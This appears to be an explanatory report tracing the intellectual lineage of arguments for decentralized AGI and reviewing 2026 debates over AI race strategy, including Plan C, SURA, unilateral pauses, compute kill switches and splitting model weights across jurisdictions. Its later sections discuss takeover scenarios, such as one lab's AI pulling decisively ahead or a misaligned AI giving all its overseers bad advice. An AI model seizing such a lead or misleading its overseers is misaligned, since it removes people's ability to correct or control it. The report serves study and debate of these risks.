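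Buterin's newer method, deep funding, tries to correct this. Jurors compare two projects at a time and judge how much each contributed to some result, because people are bad at judging large values directly. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 whether they were asked to save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Anyone can then submit an AI model that estimates the comparisons the jury didn't make, and the organizers combine the models in whatever way best matches the jury's answers. This is a small example of the relationship with AI that Buterin wants, in which AI does most of the work and people keep the final say.

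These methods can divide money fairly, but somebody still has to provide it. Buterin admitted in 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, were proprietary, so companies were building and controlling much of the defensive technology he wanted.

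## How the argument travelled between movements

Ben Goertzel, Guillaume Verdon, Vitalik Buterin and most founders of crypto-AI projects agree that no single company or state should control AGI. Goertzel reached this view in the 1990s, long before the others published theirs. Their agreement is some reason to take the conclusion seriously if they reached it separately, but much less reason if the others took it from Goertzel or they all took it from an older source.

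Four kinds of evidence could show that an idea passed from one movement to another. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. The same person belonged to both movements, or the same donor paid for both.
2. Somebody in the later movement cited the earlier one.
3. Members of both movements met, so they had a chance to exchange ideas.
4. The ideas resemble each other, which may only mean that both groups read the same books.

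### Goertzel and the crypto-AI projects

Goertzel carried the argument from AGI research into crypto by founding SingularityNET. For about twenty years he had wanted an AGI without a central owner, and blockchains gave him a way to pay the participants. Technology moved the other way, from crypto into AGI research. Six years before Buterin proposed d/acc, SingularityNET's first token ran on Ethereum, which Buterin had helped create.

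Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol endorsed a version of Goertzel's argument in 2024, when they formed the ASI Alliance with him. Both had already spent years building decentralized networks, so they probably found his argument more useful than inspiring.

There is little evidence that crypto-AI founders outside the alliance took the argument from the AGI builders. People who copy an argument usually copy some of the reasons for it, and these founders gave different ones. Bittensor's white paper began with how researchers measure AI, Erik Voorhees of Venice with censorship, and Illia Polosukhin of NEAR with corporate control of AI and users' data. None of these reasons depends on Goertzel's claim that an AGI raised in an open network would have a better character. Crypto-AI has the best-documented link to the AGI builders, but that link runs mainly through Goertzel and his partners.

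### The Extropian Principles and the e/acc notes

The case that e/acc descends from the Extropians rests largely on resemblance. The fullest Extropian text is More's *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998). Its closest e/acc counterpart is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon (as Beff Jezos) and bayeslord published in 2022.

| Subject | More, 1998 | Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
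| Central planning | No group of experts can understand or control a whole economy | Officials' simple models can't control a chaotic system |
| Experiment | Trying many solutions at once works better than one plan | A civilization with more variety adapts faster |
| Rival communities | People may form strict communities if members are free to leave | Competing "network states" would show which institutions work |
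| Space | Life should spread beyond Earth | Life should spread beyond Earth, where most free energy is |
| The human body | Humans are a transitional stage and should improve themselves | Intelligence should move into non-biological bodies |
| Purpose of technology | To improve life, never for its own sake | To help civilization capture and use more energy |
| Pace | Surge ahead, but develop powerful technologies cautiously | Accelerate, and let the market find the uses |
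| Attitude | Reject faith and welcome criticism | Have "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" |

The two texts describe how societies learn in very similar ways, but they differ much more on what that learning should achieve. Max More wanted individuals to live longer, think better and direct their own lives. Beff Jezos and bayeslord wanted civilization to grow, and they treated individuals mostly as parts of it.

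The shared objection to central planning is poor evidence that e/acc's ideas came from the Extropians, because many admirers of free markets hold the same view. Suppose that nine in ten people who had read Friedrich Hayek, but had never heard of the Extropians, would object to central planning in this way, and that everyone who learned from the Extropians would. Finding the objection in the e/acc notes would then raise the odds of Extropian influence by only a ninth. More points of the same kind add little, since anyone who accepts one of Hayek's arguments will probably accept the others.

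More was also less attached to the idea than the comparison suggests. In an early version of his principles, reproduced in Christian Transhumanism Wiki's *Principles of Extropy*, he asked Extropians to support "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes" under the heading of spontaneous order. More wrote in a 1996 message to the Extropians' mailing list, *Re: The Extropian Principles*, that deciding what to do about spontaneous order had delayed the next version, and that he would replace it with "Self-Ownership". He eventually chose "Open Society" instead. He kept his objection to rule by experts, but put more weight on free speech, the rule of law and people's right to run their own lives.

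### What Verdon and bayeslord have acknowledged

The e/acc notes don't mention the Extropians. Verdon came closest to acknowledging a debt in a Twitter conversation in early 2023, roughly transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said he had worked in physics and had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" before he met the other founders. He therefore probably knew some transhumanist ideas, though not necessarily More's.

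The founders mainly described e/acc as a reaction to their opponents. They said they met in online conversations, sometimes with only five or ten listeners at three or four in the morning, and bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Verdon also called e/acc a revolt by talented engineers against the bureaucracy of big technology companies.

Bayeslord named a more specific cause, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom called *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom argued that if some future technology allowed a small group to destroy civilization, preventing that might require worldwide surveillance and a much stronger world authority. Bayeslord took this as a recommendation and feared that wealthy effective altruists such as Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were gaining enough political power to bring it about.

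Bostrom took part in the Extropians' discussions, and e/acc's founders argued against his paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He is therefore a documented link between the Extropians and e/acc, though as an opponent of e/acc's founders. Buterin responded to the same paper and took the example of the "freedom tag" from it. This shared opponent helps explain why e/acc and d/acc both worry about surveillance, even though Buterin takes Bostrom's original fear of catastrophic technologies far more seriously than Verdon does.

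The best evidence for an Extropian influence is the name of Verdon's company, Extropic. In Truthdig, Émile Torres argues that Verdon borrowed the word from the Extropians, who had popularized it three decades earlier. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, so Verdon, a physicist designing chips based on thermodynamics, could have liked the word without adopting the Extropians' politics.

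A mistake in the notes counts against a close connection. Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology, "in contrast to transhumanism". But More had called humans a transitional stage and looked forward to a posthuman synthesis of people and technology, as anyone who had studied his principles should have known. The mistake isn't conclusive, because founders of movements sometimes exaggerate how much they differ from their predecessors.

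More himself believes in the connection. In a November 2024 newsletter, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he announced an essay on e/acc's "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and in the work of writers who had predicted a technological singularity. He criticized e/acc for contrasting itself with transhumanism and for telling people to follow the will of the universe, but concluded that it was more right than wrong. His opinion deserves weight because he knows the Extropian texts so well. But by calling the roots "unacknowledged" he conceded that e/acc's founders had not cited them, and he has an interest in receiving credit.

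Giulio Prisco, who joined the Extropians in the 1990s, wrote in Turing Church that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". This shows that e/acc appealed to a former Extropian, but it doesn't show that Extropians inspired it.

### Nick Land

Jezos and bayeslord did cite another predecessor, the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s, Land and colleagues at Warwick University argued that capitalism was a kind of intelligence that was growing beyond human control and might eventually not need humans. Land later moved to China and wrote in favour of replacing democracies with states run like companies.

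In a footnote to the e/acc notes, the founders remarked that Land "also" stressed the idea that capitalism is intelligent. "Also" leaves it unclear whether they got the idea from Land or noticed the similarity afterwards. Their phrase "technocapital singularity" closely resembles Land's vocabulary, and the word "accelerationism" had been attached to his ideas for years. The evidence connecting e/acc to Land is better than any connecting it to the Extropians.

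In the 2023 conversation, Marc Andreessen tried to summarize Land for the founders, warning that he was no expert. He said science, technology and finance had combined a few centuries ago to create an intelligence that didn't belong to any one person. He described a company as a crude AI made of people and machines, and said engineers were now starting to build AI "the real way". Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, pointed out that in this account capitalism might not serve humanity at all. Andreessen agreed that on Land's view people might be its slaves. But he and Masad decided the process was good, and Masad said this was what "effective" meant in the movement's name.

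Land probably supplied much of e/acc's picture of an intelligent, unstoppable market. He is a less likely source of its argument for spreading power, because if people are slaves of capitalism, they gain little freedom when more companies compete to own AI. Mother Jones' *Merchants of Death* (2024) traces e/acc to Land but notes that its supporters distance themselves from him, understandably given his politics.

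The two proposed ancestors may not be entirely separate. Ecstatic Integration describes Land's accelerationism as a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism. That captures the difference in mood fairly well, but Land's group drew heavily on the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari and on cyberpunk novels. Land and More reached similar conclusions about technology and markets, though this doesn't show that Land learned his from More.

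### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres places e/acc within a much larger family of movements. In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect an explosion of machine intelligence, modern cosmists hope to transform the universe, and longtermists give great moral weight to people in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, share founders and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their followers use visions of utopia and extinction to justify building AGI.

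Torres considers e/acc a variant of this bundle and calls its quarrel with longtermists a "family dispute". Besides the name Extropic, Torres points to the Extropians' "proactionary principle", that people should count the harm from not developing a technology as well as the harm from developing it. Andreessen used similar reasoning when he wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. But economists would call this an opportunity cost, and an investor would probably know the idea without having learned it from the Extropians.

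Torres is more convincing about how close the opposing sides are. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute began with the aim of accelerating progress towards AI, then abandoned that aim. Somebody on Twitter asked for a name for a version of e/acc that excluded nuclear and biological weapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, and Rob Bensinger of the same institute answered that the existing word was "doomer". Buterin's d/acc would also fit the description quite well.

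However, this closeness makes the theory less useful for explaining decentralization. The bundle includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AGI, and Goertzel, who wants to build it openly. Their shared background can't explain why they disagree about who should be allowed to build AGI.

Brennan makes a related complaint in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, arguing that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as though they held them all. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the TESCREAL theory a left-wing conspiracy theory that ignores contradictions between the movements. The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that it leaves out much of the history of AI.

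Transhumanists disagree about what transhumanism is. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* observes that More tries to protect his own definition while more influential transhumanists, including Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, contradict its central principles. In Mindplex, a magazine that grew out of SingularityNET, a writer discussing Torres's work suspected that many transhumanist readers would find the wilder visions fantastic.

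Gebru and Torres are right that many of these people knew one another, and that a surprising number hoped to fill the universe with minds. But social ties show only that an idea could have spread, not that it did. The alleged descent from eugenics is even less relevant, because it doesn't determine whether one company should control AGI.

### Buterin's two inheritances

Buterin's ties to AI safety are much better documented than his ties to Goertzel. In 2017 he gave cryptocurrency worth about $764,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky's organization is now called. In 2021 he gave Shiba Inu coins nominally worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce catastrophic risks and organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Buterin funded work on AI risk long before he wrote about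 d/acc, so he didn't adopt the concern to please both sides.

Buterin also borrowed specific ideas. In 2002, Bostrom introduced the idea behind the "differential" in d/acc, and Buterin's argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek resources is standard in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work.

Robin Hanson is another connection between the movements. Ottawa Citizen (1995) named him as chief among the thinkers in the Extropians' magazine. He later proposed "futarchy", in which voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. Buterin wrote an introduction to futarchy in 2014, while he was designing Ethereum, and suggested using it to govern decentralized organizations. Ten years later the two appeared together at the first d/acc summit. So a former Extropian influenced how Buterin thinks about decentralized government, although futarchy isn't an argument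 about who should own AGI.

Buterin also shares the Extropians' interest in living longer. In 2018 he gave about $2.4 million to the SENS Research Foundation, which studies how to repair the damage of ageing. In spring 2023 he organized Zuzalu, a two-month gathering in Montenegro where people working on longevity, cryptography and AI lived together. It was also an experiment with the "network state", crypto investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea for communities that form online and then acquire land. Jezos and bayeslord had praised the same idea in their notes the previous year, so Srinivasan's influence can be traced in both e/acc and Buterin, though Buterin was more critical of him.

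The acknowledgements in *My techno-optimism* show how many groups Buterin consulted before he published d/acc:

- Nate Soares was one of the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped found the Future of Life Institute and had funded much of the early work on AI risk.
- Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen's investment firm and later advised the Trump White House on AI.
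- Vincent Weisser had worked on crypto funding for longevity research and soon afterwards co-founded the decentralized training company Prime Intellect.

Buterin thanked people from AI safety, venture capital and crypto-AI for feedback and review. They all had a chance to object before the essay appeared, which may help explain why he answered each side's main worry instead of only one. Being thanked doesn't mean that they agreed with him or gave him the idea.

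Buterin's ties suggest that d/acc had two main sources. He got much of his case for caution about AI from people who had argued with Goertzel about the dangers of open AGI. His distrust of central control came from cryptocurrency, where he had worked for years before he applied that distrust to AI.

### Older sources they had in common

Three older traditions could have produced most of the resemblance without any movement copying another.

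The Observer (1995) listed Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand among the Extropians' influences, along with complexity theory, which studies how order emerges when many parts interact. Max More told the Ottawa Citizen that this research supported his economics and pointed to "a system without people in the middle". Verdon describes adaptive systems in very similar terms, but he could have taken the ideas from physics, and Andreessen could have taken them directly from Hayek. The Atlas Society, which promotes Rand's philosophy, has an author page titled *Gill Verdon* that connects him to her admirers too. The page identifies him as the man behind Beff Jezos, so it probably dates from after Forbes revealed this and is little evidence of where e/acc came from.

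In 1992 a group of programmers known as the cypherpunks started a mailing list to promote cryptography as a defence against spying by governments and companies. The group shared many members with the Extropians. According to The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species*, people on the Extropians' own list were especially interested in cryptography, anonymous digital cash and the singularity. Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo belonged to both groups. Dai and Szabo designed forerunners of Bitcoin, and Finney received the first Bitcoin payment. Ethereum and Bittensor both built on Bitcoin's example, so nearly every crypto-AI project draws in some way on the work of people who once talked with the Extropians.

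In *The Future Is Extropian*, Axios (2025) goes further and traces Bitcoin, AGI research, rationalism and the study of existential risk to a shared Extropian lineage. (Axios here is a former administrator of the Extropians' list, not the news outlet.) Individual members did make real contributions, but this kind of history is selective. A busy list of clever programmers and philosophers will have some connection to most later developments in technology. Finney and Yudkowsky could both draw entirely different lessons from it. Crypto-AI projects certainly inherited the idea of money without a central bank, but that doesn't mean their argument about AGI came from the same source.

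The campaign for open weights can be explained by the history of open-source software, without an Extropian origin. According to The New Atlantis, open-source programmers in the late 1990s and early 2000s insisted that nobody should restrict how people used their code or hold programmers liable for what users did with it. Opponents of California's SB 1047 said much the same about AI models twenty years later. Programmers had also fought US export laws that treated strong cryptography as a weapon, which the government then relaxed. Many people in technology therefore already believed that governments exaggerate the danger of publishing code.

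These habits carried over easily to AI in the 2023 Twitter conversation, which took place as copies of Meta's LLaMA model were spreading over BitTorrent, a system for sharing files without a central server. Masad was delighted, and thought this proved that nobody could lock AI down. Verdon expected that a market with millions of people adapting models would beat 200 researchers in San Francisco. Another participant, Anton, complained that the cypherpunks had "got rich off crypto and stopped doing anything". The speakers talked about software, file sharing and competition, which they all knew, and didn't need a theory of AGI from the 1990s.

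### What changed on the way

Goertzel favoured openness mainly because he thought it would affect the AGI's character. Crypto-AI founders mostly focused instead on who owns the AI, and Verdon trusted that customers would choose systems that served them. This change made the argument easier to promote, but it also removed Goertzel's explanation of why a decentralized AGI would treat people well.

Some interest in AIs as moral beings survived. In the 2023 conversation, Masad worried that it might be immoral to design an AGI and then keep it as a prisoner or slave. Goertzel worried at least as much about how an AGI would treat people as about how people would treat it.

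Much of e/acc also dropped the Extropians' caution. Max More had favoured gradual reform because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. Jezos and bayeslord cited the same complexity as a reason for governments to leave technology alone. Buterin reintroduced caution, but he took it from AI safety researchers rather than from More.

Poorer countries became less prominent in the argument as it spread. Goertzel had helped start an AI laboratory in Ethiopia, and he still asks who would provide a basic income in the Central African Republic. Masad mentioned poor countries in 2023, but mainly to accuse international organizations of keeping modern technology from them. A token that anyone may buy does little for people without money to buy it or computers to earn it. Buterin has done more in practice, since his donations paid for Covid relief in India and supported an Indian vaccine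 developer, but d/acc has no plan for sharing the income from AGI with countries that don't build it.

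## Whether many competing AIs would be safer than a few supervised ones

Apart from Goertzel's claim that an open network would give AGI a better character, the safety case for decentralization rests mostly on competition. Supporters say that if many people have powerful AIs, they can resist one another, so no single bad AI or ambitious owner will be able to take over. Many AI safety researchers worry that somebody is more likely to build a dangerous system if more people are able to.

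In 2026, Vitalik Buterin argued with people on both sides of the question of whether many competing AIs would be safer than a few supervised ones. In March he debated Guillaume Verdon, who worries much less about AI than Buterin does. In November he criticized the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks that safety-minded labs may have to win the AI race.

### The arithmetic of more developers

Suppose that each developer has a 2% chance of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe, and that one developer's mistake makes the others' mistakes neither more nor less likely. Each then has a 98% chance of avoiding disaster. With n developers, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

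P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

This gives a total risk of about 10% for five developers and 64% for 50. Open weights can greatly increase the number of developers, because everyone who alters a published model in effect becomes one. If 10,000 people each have a one in 10,000 chance of turning it into something catastrophic, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%.

This is the simplest argument for having few developers and watching them closely. It relies on three assumptions, and people in the debate reject each of them:

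- **Independence.** If developers copy one another's methods, they may all make the same mistake or all avoid it. Suppose half of each developer's 2% comes from a flaw they all share. The total for 50 developers then falls from 64% to about 40%, but if the shared flaw appears, no rival will have a sound AI to respond with. Developers also affect how careful the others are. If competition doubles the risk at each of five labs, the total rises from 10% to about 18%. Alexander and Buterin both think races work this way, though they disagree about what a careful lab should do about it.
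- **One release is decisive.** Verdon and Buterin expect other people's AIs and defences to contain many bad systems. If defenders contain nine in ten, each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe falls to 0.2%, and 50 developers are about as dangerous as five were without defences.
- **Only accidents matter.** The formula gives its best score to a world with a single developer, and ignores what that developer might do with a monopoly. Nearly everyone who favours decentralization objects to this, and so do some safety researchers.

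Good defences would also cut the total risk from five developers to about 1%. So anyone who prefers 50 developers has to show that having that many would make the defences much better, or that having only five would make tyranny more likely.

### Buterin and Verdon

a16z crypto, the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, released the March debate as a podcast episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Its chief technology officer, Eddy Lazzarin, took part, as did Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs. The topics a16z crypto lists for the episode include e/acc, d/acc, and whether crypto could become a "trust layer" between humans and AI, which is closer to its own business. Neither Buterin nor Jezos represented a frontier lab or the people who want to stop AI altogether, so the debate was between two kinds of accelerationist.

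Verdon thinks officials know too little to steer AI well, while Buterin thinks treaties and subsidies have steered technology successfully before. In practice they are closer than this suggests, because most of what Buterin wants first is funding for defences such as air filters, which doesn't require predicting which AI designs will succeed. Verdon's objection is much stronger against Buterin's fallback, a switch that would cut the world's AI computing power by 90% or more, because somebody would have to judge when the danger justified using it.

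Buterin and Verdon also disagree about what delaying AGI would achieve. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI could prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive, so the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. Buterin expects a well-timed pause to reduce the risk by more than that, provided people use it to build defences. Verdon believes that anyone who slows down will lose to competitors who don't, and that dwelling on catastrophe makes one more likely. If he is right, delay would lead to more deaths without making extinction less likely.

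The two programmes conflict most directly over hardware. Verdon wants ordinary people to own the chips that AI needs. If the 10,000-fold gain in efficiency he promises applied to training, a run that now needs 100 megawatts would need 10 kilowatts, about what eight households use. Buterin's switch would work only on industrial hardware, so chips that efficient would make it almost useless. Buterin expects ordinary computers to catch up eventually, but Verdon's success would shorten the period in which the switch could be used.

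Verdon and Buterin both fear that a small group could have far better AI than everyone else, and both want individuals to have AI of their own. Verdon mainly worries that governments and big companies will form a cartel to protect one another from competition. Buterin thinks free competition could also produce a monopoly, depending on how AI improves.

### How a small lead can become a large one

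Buterin explained in his interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between their capabilities stay the same. A company that is 10% ahead today would still be 10% ahead when both systems are a thousand times better, so its rivals could continue to restrain it.

If AI speeds up its own development, growth can be faster than exponential, and the leader pulls away. Suppose an AI's percentage rate of improvement is proportional to how capable it already is:

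dx/dt = x²

Here x is capability, in arbitrary units. The leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1. When the follower reaches 5, the leader is at about 9. When the follower reaches 10, the leader is at 110, so a 10% advantage has become an elevenfold one without cheating, secrecy or government help.

Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. Whoever makes the discovery first could use the added power to find all the other possible improvements before anyone else.

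The formula can't hold for long, since it soon predicts infinite capability, and real developers have to wait for chips, electricity and experiments. But it shows that competition among many AIs isn't always stable. It works well if progress is steady and rivals can copy one another quickly. If each advance speeds up the next, a market with 50 developers may end up with one, after taking all the risks of having 50. Verdon's case for competition depends on steady progress, although he also expects AI to transform civilization very quickly.

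### What Plan C and SURA are

The dispute with Alexander is about what the few labs already ahead should do. Alexander writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In autumn 2026 he published *Against SURA* on the forum LessWrong.

Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for a view he opposes. As he defines it, companies that take the danger seriously must stop building more powerful AI even if their competitors continue, their worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others race on.

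Jacob Coxon did roughly what SURA recommends to employees when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The two agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to stay at the lab.

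Alexander uses "Plan A" for a global pause and "Plan C" for what happens without one. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarizes Plan C in four steps:

1. Labs that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as possible.
2. Just before AI becomes superintelligent in a dangerous way, these labs agree to pause. There may be only one of them by then.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe, meaning that it shares human values.
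4. They release that AI at the last moment before the less careful labs catch up.

### Alexander's case

Alexander prefers Plan A and supports working for it. His main argument is that a global pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in futures where the race continues, and people should protect that chance too. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out this argument step by step in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

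To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance without one. The overall chance of survival is 58%, and more than two thirds of it comes from futures without a pause. Now suppose a SURA campaign raises the chance of a pause to 30%, but persuades so many careful people to leave the labs that the chance of surviving without a pause falls to 40%. The overall chance of survival drops to 55%, even though a pause is more likely.

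Alexander thinks SURA does this damage because Plan C depends on careful labs leading the race and employing careful people. If they leave, the race continues among the people who worry least. Plan A needs other things, such as public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that everyone has stopped. He also argues that SURA makes a global pause less likely.

Alexander then asks what someone would have to believe for SURA to make sense. They might think that aligning AI is nearly hopeless, at least during a race, so it hardly matters who wins. Or they might think that building superintelligence under these conditions is wrong whatever the consequences, that careful labs use up valuable time by racing, or that resignations do much to bring about a pause. He doubts that these beliefs are strong enough to justify giving up the lead.

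Nicholas Decker's *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) adds the economic argument that monitoring a training run and waiting when something looks risky both cost money, which a lab with a lead and some market power can afford but a lab in a tight race can't. Decker concludes that if the leaders stopped now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI startup Mechanize sponsored the post, though he says his views are independent of it.

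Decker is replying directly to people who want 50 developers of equal strength. Competition normally forces firms to stop spending on things their customers don't pay for. Safety for the rest of humanity is one of those things, so a perfectly competitive AI market might provide very little of it. A lab with a lead over its competitors has room to provide more, though nothing obliges it to.

### Rival good labs

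Buterin published his reply on 28 November, with "medium confidence in all of this", and argued mostly from Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander's essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* distinguishes symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right. Buterin thinks racing to superintelligence is a symmetric weapon, because a reckless lab that believes in its own goodness can follow Plan C as easily as a careful one.

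He therefore compares Plan C with the open nationalism of some American technologists, who want their country to dominate AI. He finds Alexander's version wiser and better intentioned, but says the two plans amount to "basically the exact same thing". That overstates the similarity, because a lab that actually pauses at the dangerous point behaves very differently from one that uses its lead to dominate. But until that point, the Chinese government or a rival in California can't tell which kind of lab they are watching, so they have to respond to the race they can see.

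If several labs adopt Plan C, each has a reason to fear the others. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin expects a lab that considers itself safety-focused to see a competitor that moves faster or uses weaker safeguards as a threat to humanity. The competitor would see the first lab the same way. To protect their leads, both would become more secretive and trust fewer people.

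Buterin calls this a "small-coalition" way of thinking. He believes intellectual circles around AI in the San Francisco area have moved from looking for rules that very different people could all accept to deciding which small group should win. A small coalition can act quickly, but outsiders have reason to resist it, and members have reason to wonder when they will be excluded too.

The history of the frontier labs supports him, because people who distrusted the existing labs repeatedly added competitors to the race they were worried about. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control AGI. A group who wanted more emphasis on safety left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

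Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, which is some evidence that rivals can agree once they are frightened enough. But supporting a slowdown in public is much easier than stopping while a competitor might be cheating, which the labs have not yet had to do.

EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports a further complaint, that the labs' plans for sharing wealth after winning the race mainly concern people in their own countries. Somebody in Nigeria or Indonesia would have no legal claim on the gains, so it is hard to see why they should support an American lab's race just because the lab means well.

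### How much time a lead would buy

Plan C needs a lead long enough to be useful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is in effect following a version of the plan. In CA23's account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control. It will then pause to use its lead for alignment research, before building superintelligence and gambling on a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to end the danger from everyone else.

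CA23 acknowledges that the strategy is one of very few complete plans anybody has written down, that commercial success has given Anthropic influence over policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But it predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead when the company needs one.

A month is very little time to solve a problem researchers have worked on for decades. AI assistants might do years' worth of research in that month, but the lab would have to trust their results before it knew how to make AIs trustworthy. If CA23 is right about the lead, Plan C mainly determines which lab takes that risk.

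### Stopping alone

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticized Alexander almost four weeks before Buterin did and for different reasons. He was less concerned than Buterin with who holds power. He started from the view that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that many of the futures in which humanity survives have no global pause. But he thinks few real campaigns would empty the careful labs. A moderate one might get some people to resign, frighten politicians and make the remaining labs more cautious, which would help with or without a pause. In the invented example above, the campaign does harm only if it lowers the chance of survival without a pause from 50% to below about 44%. Nobody can measure that chance, so Alexander and Mowshowitz can disagree about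 it even if they agree on the structure of the problem.

Mowshowitz also thinks that quitting the major labs and raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's resignation is a modest example, since it drew a public admission from a senior colleague but didn't stop anyone from training a model.

A lab doesn't have to choose between racing and giving up for good, as Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, describes a pause that would work like this:

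1. One frontier lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities too.
2. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else.
3. It keeps its staff, and moves them to alignment research and to improving existing products.
4. It invites other companies and countries to join and to help strengthen the rules.
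5. If the others don't pause in response, it starts training again.

A lab that pauses on its own loses at most the time it spends paused, and it learns whether its rivals were racing only because it was, which argument can't settle. Alexander would rather have labs agree beforehand to pause if the others do. Irving replies that such a deal isn't necessarily easier, because a company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what other companies are doing, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

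This proposal avoids Alexander's best objection because the careful lab returns to the race if no other lab follows. It suits a lab that leads by several months much better than one that leads by several weeks. Anthropic tried something similar on a small scale when, according to Amodei, it delayed training its next model by six weeks.

### Ukraine, Mexico and the doomsday device

Alexander answered Buterin on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces part of the reply. Alexander says that he too favours symmetric rules and bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that people should then press the better side to surrender.

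He argued by comparison that war is evil, but nobody should ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He said a world without nuclear weapons would be better, but a country shouldn't give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He also said he dislikes Twitter but stays on it because dishonest people would dominate the discussion if honest people left.

Ben Pace answered with his own comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asked whether a government that stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest its members too. In another, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competition's.

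The two sets of comparisons differ in whether the good side's weapon threatens everybody. Ukraine's army wouldn't endanger humanity by winning, but a superintelligence might, even if a careful lab built it, because nobody yet knows how to make one reliably share human values. Alexander's comparisons fit AI better if careful labs are much more likely than careless ones to succeed at this, and Pace's fit better if their chances are nearly the same. The militia also illustrates Buterin's worry, since its plan ends with a promise to give the power back.

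### Splitting a model between countries

Buterin's alternative goes beyond adding more labs to include widely available defensive AI, more open weights and oversight by several countries. EconoTimes reports that he also suggested a "transparent sandbox" for the most powerful systems. The sandbox would physically divide a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organization held the full set.

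A large neural network answers a question by passing numbers through many layers in turn. Operators could keep the early, middle and last layers in three different countries. No single operator could then run, copy or secretly retrain the model. Pluralis has a similar design to protect contributors' investment, while Buterin wants to prevent anyone from taking control.

Distance would make the model slow but still usable. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If the three sites were that far apart, each word or part of a word would need about 150 milliseconds of travel, so the model could produce only six or seven a second. A person reading the answer could tolerate that speed, but it would be a serious handicap for an AI that has to write millions of lines of code. A lab would therefore be unlikely to accept the arrangement unless its competitors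 had to accept it too.

The arrangement would also give every host country a veto, because any of them could switch off its part. That would help if the model turned out to be dangerous, but a country could use the veto for blackmail if people depended on the model. Buterin's weekly signatures for AI chips have the same problem. The arrangement also protects only against the people who run the model, not against a misaligned AI that gives all three countries bad advice.

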